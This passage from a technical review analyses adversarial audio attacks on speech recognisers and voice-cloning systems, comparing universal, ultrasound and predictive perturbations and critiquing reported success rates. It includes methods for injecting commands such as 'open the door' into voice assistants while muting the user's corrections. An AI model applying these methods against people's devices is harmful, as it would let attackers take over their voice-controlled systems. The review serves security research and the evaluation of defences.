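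A speech recogniser writes each word mostly from the sound around that word, so a half-second sound played over the second word leaves the fifth word unchanged in the transcript. The attacker also has to produce one exact text out of an unlimited number of possible texts, whereas the classifier has only nine wrong answers, one of which is the target. Liu and colleagues similarly object that AdvPulse aims at a single predefined label.

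Li, Wu and colleagues tested DeepSpeech in what they call proof-of-concept experiments. A sound covering only "kitchen" in "kitchen lights off" made DeepSpeech transcribe the command as "unlock the door". The sound could affect later words because DeepSpeech's network carries information from earlier frames to later ones. The effect usually faded after two or three words, though, and "turn down the heat and start the music" needed two separate sounds. They argue that this is enough in practice because most commands to voice assistants are two to four words long. They show only individual examples and give no success rate, so the experiments establish that a short sound can work on some sentences, but not that it works in general.

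Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) also used a half-second sound on this problem in *SpecPatch*. They claim a 100% success rate against a recogniser trained with the CTC loss, both digitally and over the air, while a user was speaking. A later group, whose attack is described next, reports that the method fails once the user's command reaches about four words, close to the range that Li, Wu and colleagues found.

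### Overwriting a user's command with inaudible sound

*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a white-box attack on DeepSpeech 2, carried out while a user was giving it a command. The attack travels as ultrasound, above the range of human hearing, which removes the limit on loudness. A microphone doesn't respond exactly in proportion to the pressure on it, and this slight distortion recreates the attacker's sound within the audible range inside the device, where the recogniser receives it.

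Li, Zeng and colleagues sent ordinary spoken commands by ultrasound, and a commercial recogniser transcribed them with a character error rate of 10.8%. When a user's speech overlapped with the commands, the error rate rose to 96%, even though the commands were much louder than the speech. Ultrasound alone therefore isn't enough when the user is talking, and at least in this attack, most of the success comes from the optimisation. Google's study of targeted sounds didn't include this comparison with a plain recording.

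The attacker uses the same method to compute two sounds in advance. The first lasts 1.2 seconds and makes DeepSpeech 2 write a chosen command, such as "open the door". The second lasts five seconds and makes it write nothing. Playing the second straight after the first keeps whatever the user says next out of the transcript, including any attempt to correct the mistake. The attacker can repeat the second sound to cover a longer utterance. This addresses the fading effect in the DeepSpeech experiments, since one short sound no longer has to control words that come long after it.

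Li, Zeng and colleagues trained the sounds on 896 recorded commands from ten people and tested them in simulation on 29,150 others. The table gives the share of those test commands that each sound overrode as they raised the optimiser's amplitude limit. The shares are calculated from the counts they report.

| Amplitude limit (1 is the file's maximum) | Silenced | Changed to "open the door" |
|---|---|---|
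| 0.2 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 27.8% | 18.1% |
| 0.6 | 58.5% | 44.9% |
| 0.8 | 85.2% | 57.4% |
| 1.0 | 94.4% | 65.0% |

The limit applies before the sound passes through the simulated ultrasound channel, so it isn't comparable with the 0.02 cap on the sounds that muted Whisper. Still, the table shows how much universality depends on loudness. In a separate test with ten target commands and 7,200 recordings, success rates ranged from 92.8% to 100%, with "open the door" at 100%. The study doesn't explain why the same phrase reached only 65% in the other test. The lower figure may come from using the 1.2-second sound alone, which would leave the end of any longer command in the transcript.

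Audible attacks can't make up for the difficulty of universality this way. Li, Zeng and colleagues added simulated room echoes to Carlini and Wagner's attack and looked for one sound that turned several commands into "open the door". The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 22 dB when the sound had to work on one command to 18 dB when it had to work on five, meaning the added sound was louder relative to the speech.

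In the physical tests, a loudspeaker played the user's commands and the attack came from 4 metres away unless stated otherwise. The attack's success rate was 100% at distances from 1 to 9 metres and 88.7% at 10 metres, and it fell further beyond that. The attack succeeded in 40 of 40 trials in both an office and a laboratory, 38 of 40 in a lounge, and 37 of 40 in a corridor. Recorded noise of up to 65 decibels had little effect on the success rate, except for the sharp sounds of typing and mouse clicks, which lowered it to 87.5%.

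Inside the microphone, the attack sound has to be about as loud as the user's speech. At equal loudness, the attack's success rate ranged from 55% to 100%, depending on the overall level. It averaged 95.5% when the attack was 5 decibels louder than the speech, and was between 10% and 65% when the attack was 5 decibels quieter. AdvPulse reached 94% with a sound roughly 10 decibels quieter than the speaker. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference is what you'd expect if choosing among ten labels is much easier than replacing a spoken sentence with another.

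### How much mistiming does it tolerate?

The inaudible attack is timed to the speech. The attacker's own microphone detects when speech starts, and a program then plays the prepared sound. Li, Zeng and colleagues put the delay at 5 to 20 milliseconds to detect the voice, 5 to 15 to start playback, and up to 30 for the sound to travel. The average delay at 4 metres was about 27 milliseconds.

They trained the sounds on random offsets of up to 100 milliseconds, well above the measured delays, and fairly call this "synchronization-aided". An offset of 100 milliseconds is shorter than most words, and they don't report what happens when the sound arrives later. Words spoken before the sound begins would probably stay in the transcript, since the sound mutes only what follows.

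They say this is difficult because moving a small sound to a different position in the same sentence can change the whole transcript, which doesn't happen with a system that recognises speakers. So the two studies solve different timing problems. AdvPulse targets a system that makes one decision, and it tolerates any delay that keeps the sound within a short clip. The inaudible attack targets a system that writes text. It tolerates a delay of a tenth of a second and depends on a trigger to stay within that limit.

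*AudioFool* handles timing with a sound whose mix of frequencies stays constant, rather than by training over random shifts. Any moment of the sound resembles any other, so a delay makes little difference. This suits the command classifiers that *AudioFool* attacks, but it seems a poor fit for making a recognizer transcribe a chosen phrase, because that needs different sounds in a particular order.

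### Separating the room from the clock

Training over rooms helps a sound survive a room, while training over delays helps it work without precise timing, and an attack can use one without the other. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) describes a universal sound trained on room responses, which the attacker can fit to speech of any length. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the tests mixed the sound and the speech into one file before playing it, so the timing was always perfect.

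*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* contains the only experiment here that removes each kind of training in turn. Protopopov computed a separate perturbation offline for each recording, played the mixture through a portable loudspeaker, recorded it with a laptop, and counted how often Wav2Vec 2.0 wrote the target phrase exactly. He trained on more than 700 simulated rooms, using all of them at every step instead of drawing one at random. He ran each version with and without a penalty for exceeding the threshold of human hearing.

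| Training | Exact phrase, with penalty | Word error rate, with penalty | Word error rate, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 of 10 | 9% | 44% |
| No loudspeaker and microphone filter | 2 of 10 | 20% | 45% |
| No random time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% | 83% |
| No simulated rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% | 86% |

Word error rates are measured against the target phrase, so a lower rate means a better attack. With ten playbacks per row, the difference between four successes and one could easily be chance, but the error rates clearly show that simulated rooms matter. Without them, the attack fails completely, whether or not the penalty is on. Time shifts matter a great deal without the penalty and much less with it.

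These shifts only address alignment with Wav2Vec's frames, because the speech and the perturbation came from the same file. The experiment supports training across different rooms, but it doesn't test whether a sound still works if it starts at the wrong word.

Protopopov raised the hearing penalty only after the target phrase came out right in every simulated room, yet the best version still failed in six of ten real playbacks. That version took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with 1.1 hours without the simulated rooms, and listeners could still hear it as noise. The penalty unexpectedly improved the attack, perhaps because it required more training steps.

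Li, Zeng and colleagues ran a comparable test of their ultrasound channel. At 4 metres, sounds optimised without any model of the channel failed in all 120 trials, those optimised with a crude approximation succeeded in 26, and those optimised with a detailed model succeeded in all 120. This is evidence about microphones more than about rooms, because they describe the ultrasound as reaching the microphone free of reverberation. The echoes in their office and corridor therefore affected the user's voice but hardly affected the attack. The detailed model is also specific to a device. Sounds made for one phone worked on two others in 94.2% and 83.3% of trials, but on a third in only 31.7%.

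For audible sounds, the best evidence that training over room acoustics works comes from AdvPulse's tests on classifiers and Liu and colleagues' prepended sounds, but neither group reports how the same sounds would have done without that training. The evidence on timing is thinner. No study here shows an audible sound that can start at an arbitrary point in a long sentence and replace the whole transcript with a chosen sentence. An attack can avoid this problem by starting before the speech or by waiting for a voice to trigger it. A predictive attack can do neither for long, because it has to keep playing throughout the conversation. Neural Voice Camouflage, a predictive attack that was also demonstrated in a real room, is sensitive to delay.

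## How can an attack act on words that have not been spoken yet?

A universal attack plays the same sound whatever the speaker says. A predictive attack uses the speech so far, because someone who has talked for two seconds will probably continue in the same voice, at about the same pitch and pace. The attacker has to compute a sound from that speech quickly enough to play it over the next words.

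### Copying an offline attack

Gong and colleagues described this problem in 2019 as a series of decisions over a stream. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the incoming samples and $d$ the delay needed to compute and play a sound. The perturbation at time $t$ can then depend only on earlier samples:

$$r_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

The function $g$ is the attacker's generator. To explain why such a function could work, they drew a signal with only two points, which always comes from one of two clusters. To change the classifier's answer, the attacker has to push the second point up for one cluster and down for the other. Before the first point arrives, the attacker can only guess the direction. Once it arrives, the attacker knows the cluster, and so the direction, but not the second point's exact value.

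Gong and colleagues trained the generator to copy an expert, in this case an ordinary offline attack. They ran the expert on more than 20,000 recordings and trained the generator to predict, from only the start of a recording, the expert's output for the whole recording. Each one-second recording supplied 16,000 training examples, one for every possible cut-off, all with the same correct answer. They did not use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its decisions, because the reward would come only once, after the classifier had received the whole recording. Querying the classifier earlier would not help, because its answer to half a word is unreliable.

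The target was a classifier of ten spoken words, like the one AdvPulse attacked, and it was right 88.7% of the time. To keep the decisions simple, Gong and colleagues fixed the sound as five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and the generator controlled only when they played. It updated its five estimated times every hundredth of a second and played each burst as soon as its estimated time had arrived or passed.

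The expert searched by trial and error for the best five points in time. It kept ten candidate sets, combined them into new ones over 75 rounds, and looked for the set that most lowered the classifier's confidence in its original answer. The search needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients, so the attacker doesn't need a copy of the classifier.

With the bursts at the highest amplitude, the generator changed the classifier's answer in 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best expert. At most other amplitudes, the generator succeeded 30% to 50% as often as the expert, and it clearly beat randomly timed noise. The classifier had trained on those recordings, but the result hardly changed on recordings new to both the classifier and the generator, where the highest success rate was 42.2%.

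On average, the bursts played 0.1135 seconds away from the times the expert had chosen. When the generator had the complete recording, its estimates were still 0.1091 seconds off, so most of the timing error came from imperfect copying of the expert rather than from missing future speech. Gong and colleagues attribute part of this error to the expert, whose random search can give different answers for the same recording. Training probably made this worse by minimising the squared distance to the expert's times. If an early burst and a late burst would work equally well, the guess with the smallest squared error is the midpoint, which might not work at all.

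The attack can still act too early, before it has heard enough speech to make stable estimates. In the one recording that Gong and colleagues trace step by step, the estimates settled only after half of the speech, and by then three of the five bursts had already played.

The bursts were audible, though Gong and colleagues think they would pass for the buzz of an electronic speaker. The researchers mixed the bursts in digitally, so the experiment did not include distortion from a loudspeaker or a room.

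### Training for damage

For their Neural Voice Camouflage attack, Chiquier and colleagues trained a convolutional network $g_\theta$ directly to make DeepSpeech's transcripts less accurate, without an expert to copy. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of sound, which the attacker plays half a second later.

During training the attacker has complete recordings, so the speech that counts as the future is already on file. Write $x_{\text{past}}$ for the two seconds that go into the network, $x_{\text{next}}$ for the later stretch that the sound will cover, and $y_{\text{next}}$ for the correct text of that stretch. The training objective is

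$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{CTC-loss}\big(x_{\text{next}} + g_\theta(x_{\text{past}}),\; y_{\text{next}}\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|g_\theta(x_{\text{past}})\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Like Neekhara and colleagues' universal attack, which adjusts the samples of one sound, Chiquier and colleagues' attack aims to raise the CTC loss. Its optimiser instead adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network that can produce a different sound depending on the audio so far. DeepSpeech's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through DeepSpeech and the added sound into the network. The attacker therefore needs a copy of DeepSpeech for training. In a live attack, the trained network runs once per half-second of sound, with no gradient steps.

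The network never predicts the speech. Predicting it would be a harder task and a wasteful one, because the attacker would then have to optimise a perturbation against the predicted audio, and it would lose most of its effect on the real words. The objective asks for something looser. A network flexible enough to respond separately to every past would reach the maximum by solving, for each one,

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{CTC-loss}\big(x_{\text{next}} + \delta,\; y_{\text{next}}\big) \;\Big|\; x_{\text{past}}\Big]$$

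A predictive attack plays the sound that does the most damage on average over all the ways the speaker might continue. With no earlier speech to condition on, this is the problem that universal attacks solve. A predictive attack is in this sense a universal perturbation for a much smaller set of utterances, those that could plausibly follow the last two seconds of speech. The less varied that set is, the more the attacker gains from hearing the earlier speech.

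### From the first sound to the first protected word

Suppose someone starts talking at time zero. With two seconds of input and a half-second delay, the first four sounds play as follows.

| The network's input | The sound plays |
|---|---|
| 0.0–2.0 s | 2.5–3.0 s |
| 0.5–2.5 s | 3.0–3.5 s |
| 1.0–3.0 s | 3.5–4.0 s |
| 1.5–3.5 s | 4.0–4.5 s |

Roughly the first 2.5 seconds of speech are unprotected, which is about seven words at just under three words a second. After that, the half-second sounds play without gaps, provided that the network runs twice a second.

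The attack computes each half-second sound in 0.014 seconds, which leaves the rest of the half-second for recording, playback and the sound to travel through the air. This is about 0.03 seconds of computing per second of sound. PGD takes at least 3.13 seconds for two seconds of speech, or about 1.6 seconds per second.

In the third row of the table, the input from 1.0 to 3.0 seconds includes the half-second when the first sound was playing, so the device's microphone has recorded some of its own attack. Because of this problem, Xie and colleagues assumed that the attacker stops listening once the perturbation starts. A camouflage device can't stop listening, since it has to run for the whole conversation. But it has an exact copy of the sound it plays, so it could subtract that sound from the recording, as phones already do with echo cancellation. The subtraction would be imperfect, so the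 network's performance on clean input doesn't show how well it would work here.

### The damage to DeepSpeech

Chiquier and colleagues limited the peak of every attack to 0.008 times the peak of the speech. The table adds two columns to their word error rates. One subtracts the 11.3% of words that DeepSpeech gets wrong without an attack, and the other gives the remainder as a share of the offline attack's.

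| Attack | Word error rate | Added errors | Share of the offline gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | – | – |
| PGD, applied to the next stretch of speech | 20.5% | 9.2 points | 10% |
| Predictive, using another speaker's attack | 35.0% | 23.7 points | 26% |
| Predictive | 80.2% | 68.9 points | 77% |
| PGD, offline with the whole recording | 100.9% | 89.6 points | 100% |

The predictive attack adds about 77% as many errors as the offline attack, without any access to the words it is attacking. Chiquier and colleagues report that it jams DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as PGD does in real time, which is the ratio of the two word error rates (80.2% and 20.5%). If only the errors added by each attack are counted, the predictive attack adds about 7.5 times as many.

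A transcript with an error rate of 80.2% may still be useful to an eavesdropper. Since some of the errors may be inserted words, at least 19.8% of the spoken words must have been transcribed correctly. Which words get through matters more than how many. The attack was least effective on short, common words such as "the", which reveal the least about a conversation. But an average over all words doesn't show how often names and addresses get through, which a speaker trying to hide them would want to know.

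All these figures are for DeepSpeech. Chiquier and colleagues also tested the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 and against defences. When Xie and colleagues rebuilt it in 2026 to attack Wav2Vec 2.0, it did far less damage.

### What does the network learn from the last two seconds?

The network could have learned one all-purpose sound and played it whatever the input. To check, Chiquier and colleagues played the sound that the network had computed for one speaker over another speaker. The word error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%.

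About a third of the added errors survived the swap, so part of the sound's effect would carry over to almost any speaker. The other two thirds depend on the match between the sound and the speech. The swap changed both the voice and the words, so it can't show which of the two the network relies on. Playing a sound computed from one sentence over a different sentence by the same person would help separate them. The 35.0% is also a poor estimate of what a fixed sound could achieve at this loudness, because the swapped sounds had not been optimised to work on other speakers.

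The network probably relies more on the speaker's voice than on predicting the words. Its output starts half a second after its input ends, which skips one or two words at just under three words a second. Two seconds of speech are little help in predicting a word that far ahead, but they reveal a lot about the speaker's pitch, accent, pace and microphone.

The attack does less damage as the delay grows. This fits either explanation, since the words become harder to guess and even a steady voice changes its pitch and stress within a sentence. A shorter delay makes the attack stronger but gives a device less time to compute the sound and deliver it.

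The swap test also suggests a weakness in ordinary conversation, where people take turns. When a second person starts to speak, the sound playing over their first half-second is based entirely on the previous speaker's voice or on silence. The network's input doesn't consist entirely of the new speaker's voice until they have spoken for two seconds, and the sound based on that input starts half a second later. At the start of every turn, the attack would therefore be closer to the swapped version than to the matched one. Short replies, such as a date or a price, might end before the attack had adapted to the new speaker.

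### People, loudspeakers and rooms

The attack is meant to leave a conversation undisturbed, so people have to understand the speech as easily as before. Chiquier and colleagues had people transcribe the attacked speech, and their errors rose by only 4%. This is good evidence that the words stay intelligible. The test did not measure comfort, and listeners might find the noise tiresome after an hour even if they can transcribe a ten-second clip perfectly.

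The attack must be quiet enough for people to tolerate but loud enough to disrupt a microphone. Chiquier and colleagues aimed for roughly the volume of normal background noise. They note that the attack has to carry as far as the voice does, because the hidden microphone could be anywhere in the room.

The attack works best when the loudspeaker is next to the speaker's mouth. In the open, sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, so the voice and the attack then weaken together and their ratio is the same at any microphone. If a microphone is much closer to the speaker than to the loudspeaker, the attack is weaker relative to the voice. For a phone 25 cm from the speaker's mouth and a metre from the loudspeaker, the attack is 12 dB quieter relative to the speech than it would be at equal distances. The phone in the speaker's own hand, which is the one people worry about most,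 is therefore one of the hardest to jam.

Chiquier and colleagues also played speech and the attack together in real rooms, and they describe the attack as practically effective in realistic environments. Their evidence is a set of recordings with DeepSpeech's transcripts. These examples show that the attack can work through the air, but they aren't a measured trial like the tests of AdvPulse or of Liu and colleagues. The 80.2% figure comes from mixing the attack into recordings digitally.

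### Hiding a voice from a cloning program

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VSMask*, used the same kind of network for a different purpose. Modern voice synthesis can copy a person's voice from a short recording. Such a program contains a speaker encoder $E$, which turns a recording into a vector describing whose voice it is. VSMask adds a sound $\delta$ to the speech so that this vector describes someone else:

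$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(y)\big) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's speech, $y$ is a recording of a chosen other person, $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean squared difference, and $\lambda$ is 1. The network with weights $\theta$ predicts $\delta$ from the speech so far. It takes in 1.25 seconds of speech and outputs 0.4 seconds of sound, which plays 0.4 seconds later.

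This leaves the first 1.65 seconds unprotected, which matters more here than for transcription because someone could copy the voice from that opening alone. Wang and colleagues covered it with a universal sound of the same length, computed in advance to work on any words the user might say first. They then trained the network on speech that already had this opening sound. Neural Voice Camouflage leaves the first 2.5 seconds unprotected. A universal sound like Neekhara and colleagues' could cover that gap, but it would have to be much quieter than the ones they found most effective.

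Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the opening sound throughout, which is simpler than prediction. They made 100 cloned samples for each of 60 people, covering cloning within and across genders, and counted how many a speaker verification system accepted as genuine. The system accepts a clone when its similarity score passes 0.25.

| Protection | Clones accepted | Mean similarity score |
|---|---|---|
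| None | 86.0–93.2% | 0.546–0.612 |
| Random noise | 81.5–89.0% | 0.473–0.538 |
| The same universal sound, repeated | 8.6–12.5% | 0.156–0.203 |
| Prediction (VSMask) | 0% | 0.056–0.104 |
| Offline PGD | 0% | 0.049–0.085 |

Having to predict barely weakens Wang and colleagues' attack, although it reduced the damage on DeepSpeech by about a quarter. This is probably because their attacker knows much more about the future. They trained a separate network for each user, which took under five minutes, and a user's voice is the same from one second to the next. The encoder also produces one vector for the whole recording, so an adversarial sound that misses a few words can still move the result towards the other person.

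The repeated sound did worse than VSMask even though its amplitude limit was higher, 0.12 against 0.10. An eavesdropper can also record the repeated sound during a pause in the speech and subtract it from the rest of the recording, and making the sound louder would not prevent this.

VSMask also makes it harder for voice verification systems to recognise the user when the user wants them to. The system tested recognised the real speaker 98.8% of the time from clean speech but 68.5% of the time from protected speech. Wang and colleagues say that a phone can cancel the sound from its loudspeaker before checking the user's voice. The effect on people was milder. When 25 listeners rated the noise, more than 90% of their answers were "acceptable" and only 2 of 300 were "unacceptable".

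The network takes about 13 milliseconds on a common processor, but converting the audio to a spectrogram and back takes around 200. Most of the 0.4-second delay is therefore for the conversion and a safety margin, and a network that worked on the audio directly might react sooner.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attack over the air, which Chiquier and colleagues did not. A person read aloud at about 75 decibels while a laptop half a metre away played the protective sound and a phone a metre away recorded both. The protective sound weakened the clones at an average of 46 decibels. At 50 decibels none of the clones passed verification, though most passed with white noise at the same volume. They tested only one quiet room, and they say the filter that prepares the sound for a room must be redesigned for each new room.

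The network has to be built for the specific cloning program it defends against. When Wang and colleagues built the protection for one program and cloned the voice with another, verification accepted up to 15.2% of the clones.

### Hiding who is speaking

*Adversarial Perturbation Prediction for Real-Time Protection of Speech Privacy* (2024) uses prediction against systems that identify speakers. It computes a "seed" perturbation from the speech already observed, and a second model refines the seed into a perturbation for the next stretch of speech. The streaming program can then add this perturbation as it plays the original speech, with no extra delay. Averaged over several speaker recognition methods, the share of correct first guesses fell by 89%. The equal error rate, at which a system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, rose to 36%. Random guessing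 would give an equal error rate of 50%, so some information about the speaker remains.

An attacker needs to predict speech only when they can't delay it. *VoiceBlock* (O'Reilly et al., 2022) protects speakers by altering their own audio stream, for example before it leaves the computer in a call. Its network learns a filter that changes over time, and it runs in real time on a single processor thread. A program in that position can wait for a few milliseconds of speech, alter it and pass it on. This slightly delays the call, which the 2024 paper considers a serious flaw in earlier real-time methods. In a room, the attacker can't delay the speech because the voice reaches the hidden microphone directly.

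### Can a predictive attack choose the text?

There doesn't seem to be a published predictive attack that makes a recogniser write a particular sentence. Gong and colleagues aimed for any wrong word, and Chiquier and colleagues for any wrong transcript. Xie and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, name those two as the earlier attacks that respond to speech as it arrives, and their own attack is also untargeted. Liu and colleagues compare nine earlier attacks and mark three as usable on a live stream, which are AdvPulse and the two prepended sounds that mute Whisper or switch its task. All three use sounds computed in advance, as does Liu and colleagues' own attack, which can insert a chosen phrase into the transcript of live speech.

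The training objective doesn't rule out a targeted version. The attacker would replace the correct text with text of their choice and minimise the loss instead of maximising it. A predictive attacker can always ignore the speaker and play a universal sound, so listening can't weaken the attack except through the delay it adds. Nobody seems to have measured how much listening would help, for instance by allowing a quieter sound or a longer target text.

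One obstacle to forcing a chosen transcript is that a single leftover word spoils it, and Neural Voice Camouflage lets through at least 19.8% of the spoken words. Another is the network's short memory. A chosen sentence would spread over several of its half-second outputs, and each would have to continue where the last one stopped. But the network receives only two seconds of the speaker's audio, so it has no record of how much of the sentence it has already produced. The attacker could probably fix this by giving the network the target text and a counter. The opening 2.5 seconds would need a separate solution, because the recogniser may have transcribed them correctly before the attack begins.

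VSMask comes closest to a counterexample, because it steers the cloning program towards one particular person's voice. When Wang and colleagues removed that target and only pushed the vector away from the user's own, the cloned speech became noisy but still sounded like the user. A predictive method can therefore have a chosen target, and in this case the target helped. But the target voice never changes, so every half-second of sound must push towards the same voice, whereas a target sentence would require different words at different moments.

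Such an attack may also be missing because there is little need for it. Protecting privacy doesn't require a particular wrong transcript, and an attacker who wants to plant a command can play a sound before the speech starts, without listening to it.

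## Does a language model's guess at the next words make a live attack stronger?

Neural Voice Camouflage and VSMask compute a perturbation from sound alone. Words can also help predict upcoming speech, since someone who has just said "ladies and" will very probably say "gentlemen" next. The Semantic Gambit, an attack that Xie and colleagues published in 2026, transcribes the speech so far, uses a language model to continue the text, and computes a perturbation from the sound and the text together.

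The paper's main result is a word error rate of 35.63% on Wav2Vec 2.0, against 2.05% for clean speech, but this assumes that the software computes instantly. With a delay long enough for the software to keep up, the error rate is about 17%, and the language model's contribution is so small that it is hard to distinguish from chance.

### From heard words to a perturbation

A live attack with this method runs as follows.

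1. The attacker records the first one to four seconds of speech, $x_p$.
2. A copy of the recogniser, $M$, transcribes them.
3. Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens, about as many as people say in three seconds.
4. The software joins the two texts and splits them into letters, because Wav2Vec 2.0 writes letters. A generator network with 7.3 million parameters takes in these letters and the recorded sound.
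5. The generator outputs three seconds of perturbation, which the attacker plays after a delay $\tau$.

Writing $L$ for the language model and $\oplus$ for joining two texts, the generator's input is

$$H(x) = \big[\,x_p,\; M(x_p) \oplus L(M(x_p))\,\big]$$

The first stage of the generator lets all the sound frames and letters influence each other. The second compresses the result into 16 vectors, and a decoder expands these into a waveform. Xie and colleagues trained the generator to raise the recogniser's CTC loss on the correct transcript, much as Chiquier and colleagues trained theirs. They used about 28,500 LibriSpeech recordings and trained a separate generator for each combination of four listening times and three delays.

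They scale each perturbation to exactly 20 dB below the speech it covers. A live attacker couldn't do this, because that speech hasn't happened yet, but this matters little. When they estimated the loudness from the speech already heard, half of the estimates were within 1.3 dB of the actual loudness, and nine in ten were within 3.4 dB.

### Why does the text stay usable once the attack starts?

Once the perturbation starts playing, it spoils the attacker's own recordings. The transcript and its continuation come entirely from sound recorded before then, so nothing played later can alter them. Xie and colleagues state this as a formal proposition.

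That is equally true of the recorded sound. A clean recording of the first two seconds doesn't get worse when a loudspeaker starts playing in the third. The advantage of the text is that a language model can extend it past the point where the listening stopped. Extending the sound is much harder, and Chiquier and colleagues judged it infeasible.

The transcript also contains no information about the speaker that isn't in the audio, since the software computed it from the audio. The only outside information is Llama's knowledge of which words tend to follow others. The generator could in principle have learned some of this from its 28,500 training recordings, but they contain far less English than Llama's training text.

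The text also becomes outdated. To continue past the first three seconds, an attacker needs new words, which have to come from speech that the perturbation has covered. The attacker could pause and listen again. With one second of listening, one of computing and three of playing, the perturbation would cover three of every five seconds. The attacker could instead subtract the known perturbation from the microphone's recording. The experiments include neither method and stop after one three-second burst.

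### The comparison on Wav2Vec 2.0

Universal, predictive and offline attacks are nearly impossible to compare across papers because recognisers, loudness limits and definitions of success all differ. Xie and colleagues ran one of each against the same recogniser, using the same LibriSpeech recordings, three-second window and loudness. This comparison is the most useful part of the paper, even for readers who doubt its headline claim.

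The sound-only attack uses the Semantic Gambit's generator with its text input set to zero, so the two attacks differ only in the text. The "true words" attack replaces Llama's guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the speech about to be attacked, which no live attacker could have. The offline attack is PGD with 40 steps, which can use the entire recording and its correct transcript but alter only the same three seconds. The table averages the reported word error rates over the four listening times.

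| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-aided (Semantic Gambit) | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Sound only, same generator | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Universal | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| True words in place of the guess | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Offline PGD | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

The error rate is about 2% on clean speech, and white noise at the same loudness changes it by no more than 0.2 points. Every attack except the rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage clearly raises the error rate above these baselines. The headline figure of 35.63% comes from the best of the text-aided attack's 12 settings, which listens for one second and has no delay.

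### How long does the software take?

Xie and colleagues timed the steps on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. Transcribing the speech took about 6 milliseconds and generating the perturbation about 3. Llama took 654 milliseconds on average. The total was between 564 and 729 milliseconds depending on the setting, not counting the loudspeaker's response time or the time the sound takes to cross the room.

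So the no-delay and half-second columns describe attacks that don't exist yet, since even the fastest total time exceeds 500 milliseconds. Only the one-second results are attainable as measured. At that delay, the text-aided attack averages 17.0%, the sound-only attack 14.2% and the universal one 12.2%. Training for a delay of, say, 0.75 seconds might do slightly better than 17.0%, but the half-second average of 19.2% suggests the gain would be small.

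Even this comparison favors the text-aided attack, because it gives every attack the same delay although the sound-only attack doesn't have to wait for Llama. The sound-only generator takes a few milliseconds, so it can meet the half-second delay, where it averages 17.1%. The text-aided attack averages about the same, 17.0%, at one second. Judging by how much PGD changes between the two columns, starting half a second earlier accounts for less than a point of the sound-only result. On this hardware, the delay from running Llama roughly cancels the benefit of its guess at the next words.

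Xie and colleagues point out that a smaller language model or better serving software would cut the delay without any other change to the attack, and this seems right. But speed alone wouldn't remove the mismatch between the guessed words and the speech that the perturbation covers. Llama's 15 tokens cover roughly the three seconds after the attacker stops listening. If the perturbation starts a second later, the first third of the guess refers to words that have already been spoken, and the last second of the perturbation has no guessed words to go with it. A longer guess would fix that but would take longer to produce.

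### Can a guess beat the whole recording?

With no delay, the text-aided attack beats offline PGD at every listening time, averaging 27.9% to PGD's 14.2%. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model makes up for the speech the attacker can't hear.

A text-aided attack can score higher than PGD, but it can't be stronger than the best offline attack. An offline attacker may choose any perturbation that fits the window and the loudness limit, including the one the text-aided generator produced, so the best offline attack is at least as good on every recording. If PGD scores lower, it failed to find the best perturbation, and its column isn't an upper bound. PGD had the full recording and the correct transcript, so a lack of information doesn't explain the lower score.

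Other work also suggests that this PGD is weak. Chiquier and colleagues ran offline PGD on Wav2Vec 2.0 under a tighter loudness limit and got a word error rate of 94.5%. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports a 100% word-level success rate for untargeted attacks on the large version of Wav2Vec 2.0, at both 22 dB and 30 dB. On Whisper, *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that PGD added 35 to 89 points to the word error rate at 40 dB, where the perturbation has a tenth of the amplitude allowed here. Offline attacks normally alter the whole recording, so the three-second window explains some of the gap, but not why PGD garbled fewer words inside the window than a generator that had no access to their audio.

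One possible cause is the CTC loss. PGD raises the loss on the correct transcript as a whole, and a few frames that give very high probability to wrong letters can make that transcript extremely improbable while most of the words still come out right. Two quick checks would help. One is to compare the loss that PGD reached with the loss from the generator's perturbation, and the other is to start PGD from the generator's output and see how much further it gets.

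The second surprise is that Llama's guesses beat the true words in nine of the 12 settings. Xie and colleagues suggest that slightly wrong guesses keep the generator from overfitting to one exact sentence, so it learns to disrupt a range of plausible ones. This is reasonable, as noisy training inputs sometimes help in machine learning. But it doesn't explain why the true words do better in three of the four settings with a one-second delay. Stale guesses could explain that, because the true words always describe the speech under attack, however late the attack starts.

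The sound-only attack also beat the attack given the true next words in four of the 12 settings. The ordering varies between settings, so it is hard to base a theory on it.

### How much do the results vary by chance?

Some pairs of settings in the paper attack the same speech. An attacker who listens for one second and waits for one second perturbs the stretch from 2 to 5 seconds, and so does an attacker who listens for two seconds and doesn't wait. Both settings need clips of at least five seconds, so the test recordings are also the same. The second attacker hears everything the first one hears plus one more second, so the second attack should do at least as well. An attack that ignores the speech should get equal results in both settings.

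In each cell below, the first figure is for the attacker who waits and the second for the one who doesn't.

| Attack | 2–5 s | 3–6 s | 4–7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PGD | 14.58 / 14.46 | 13.17 / 13.21 | 12.02 / 12.18 |
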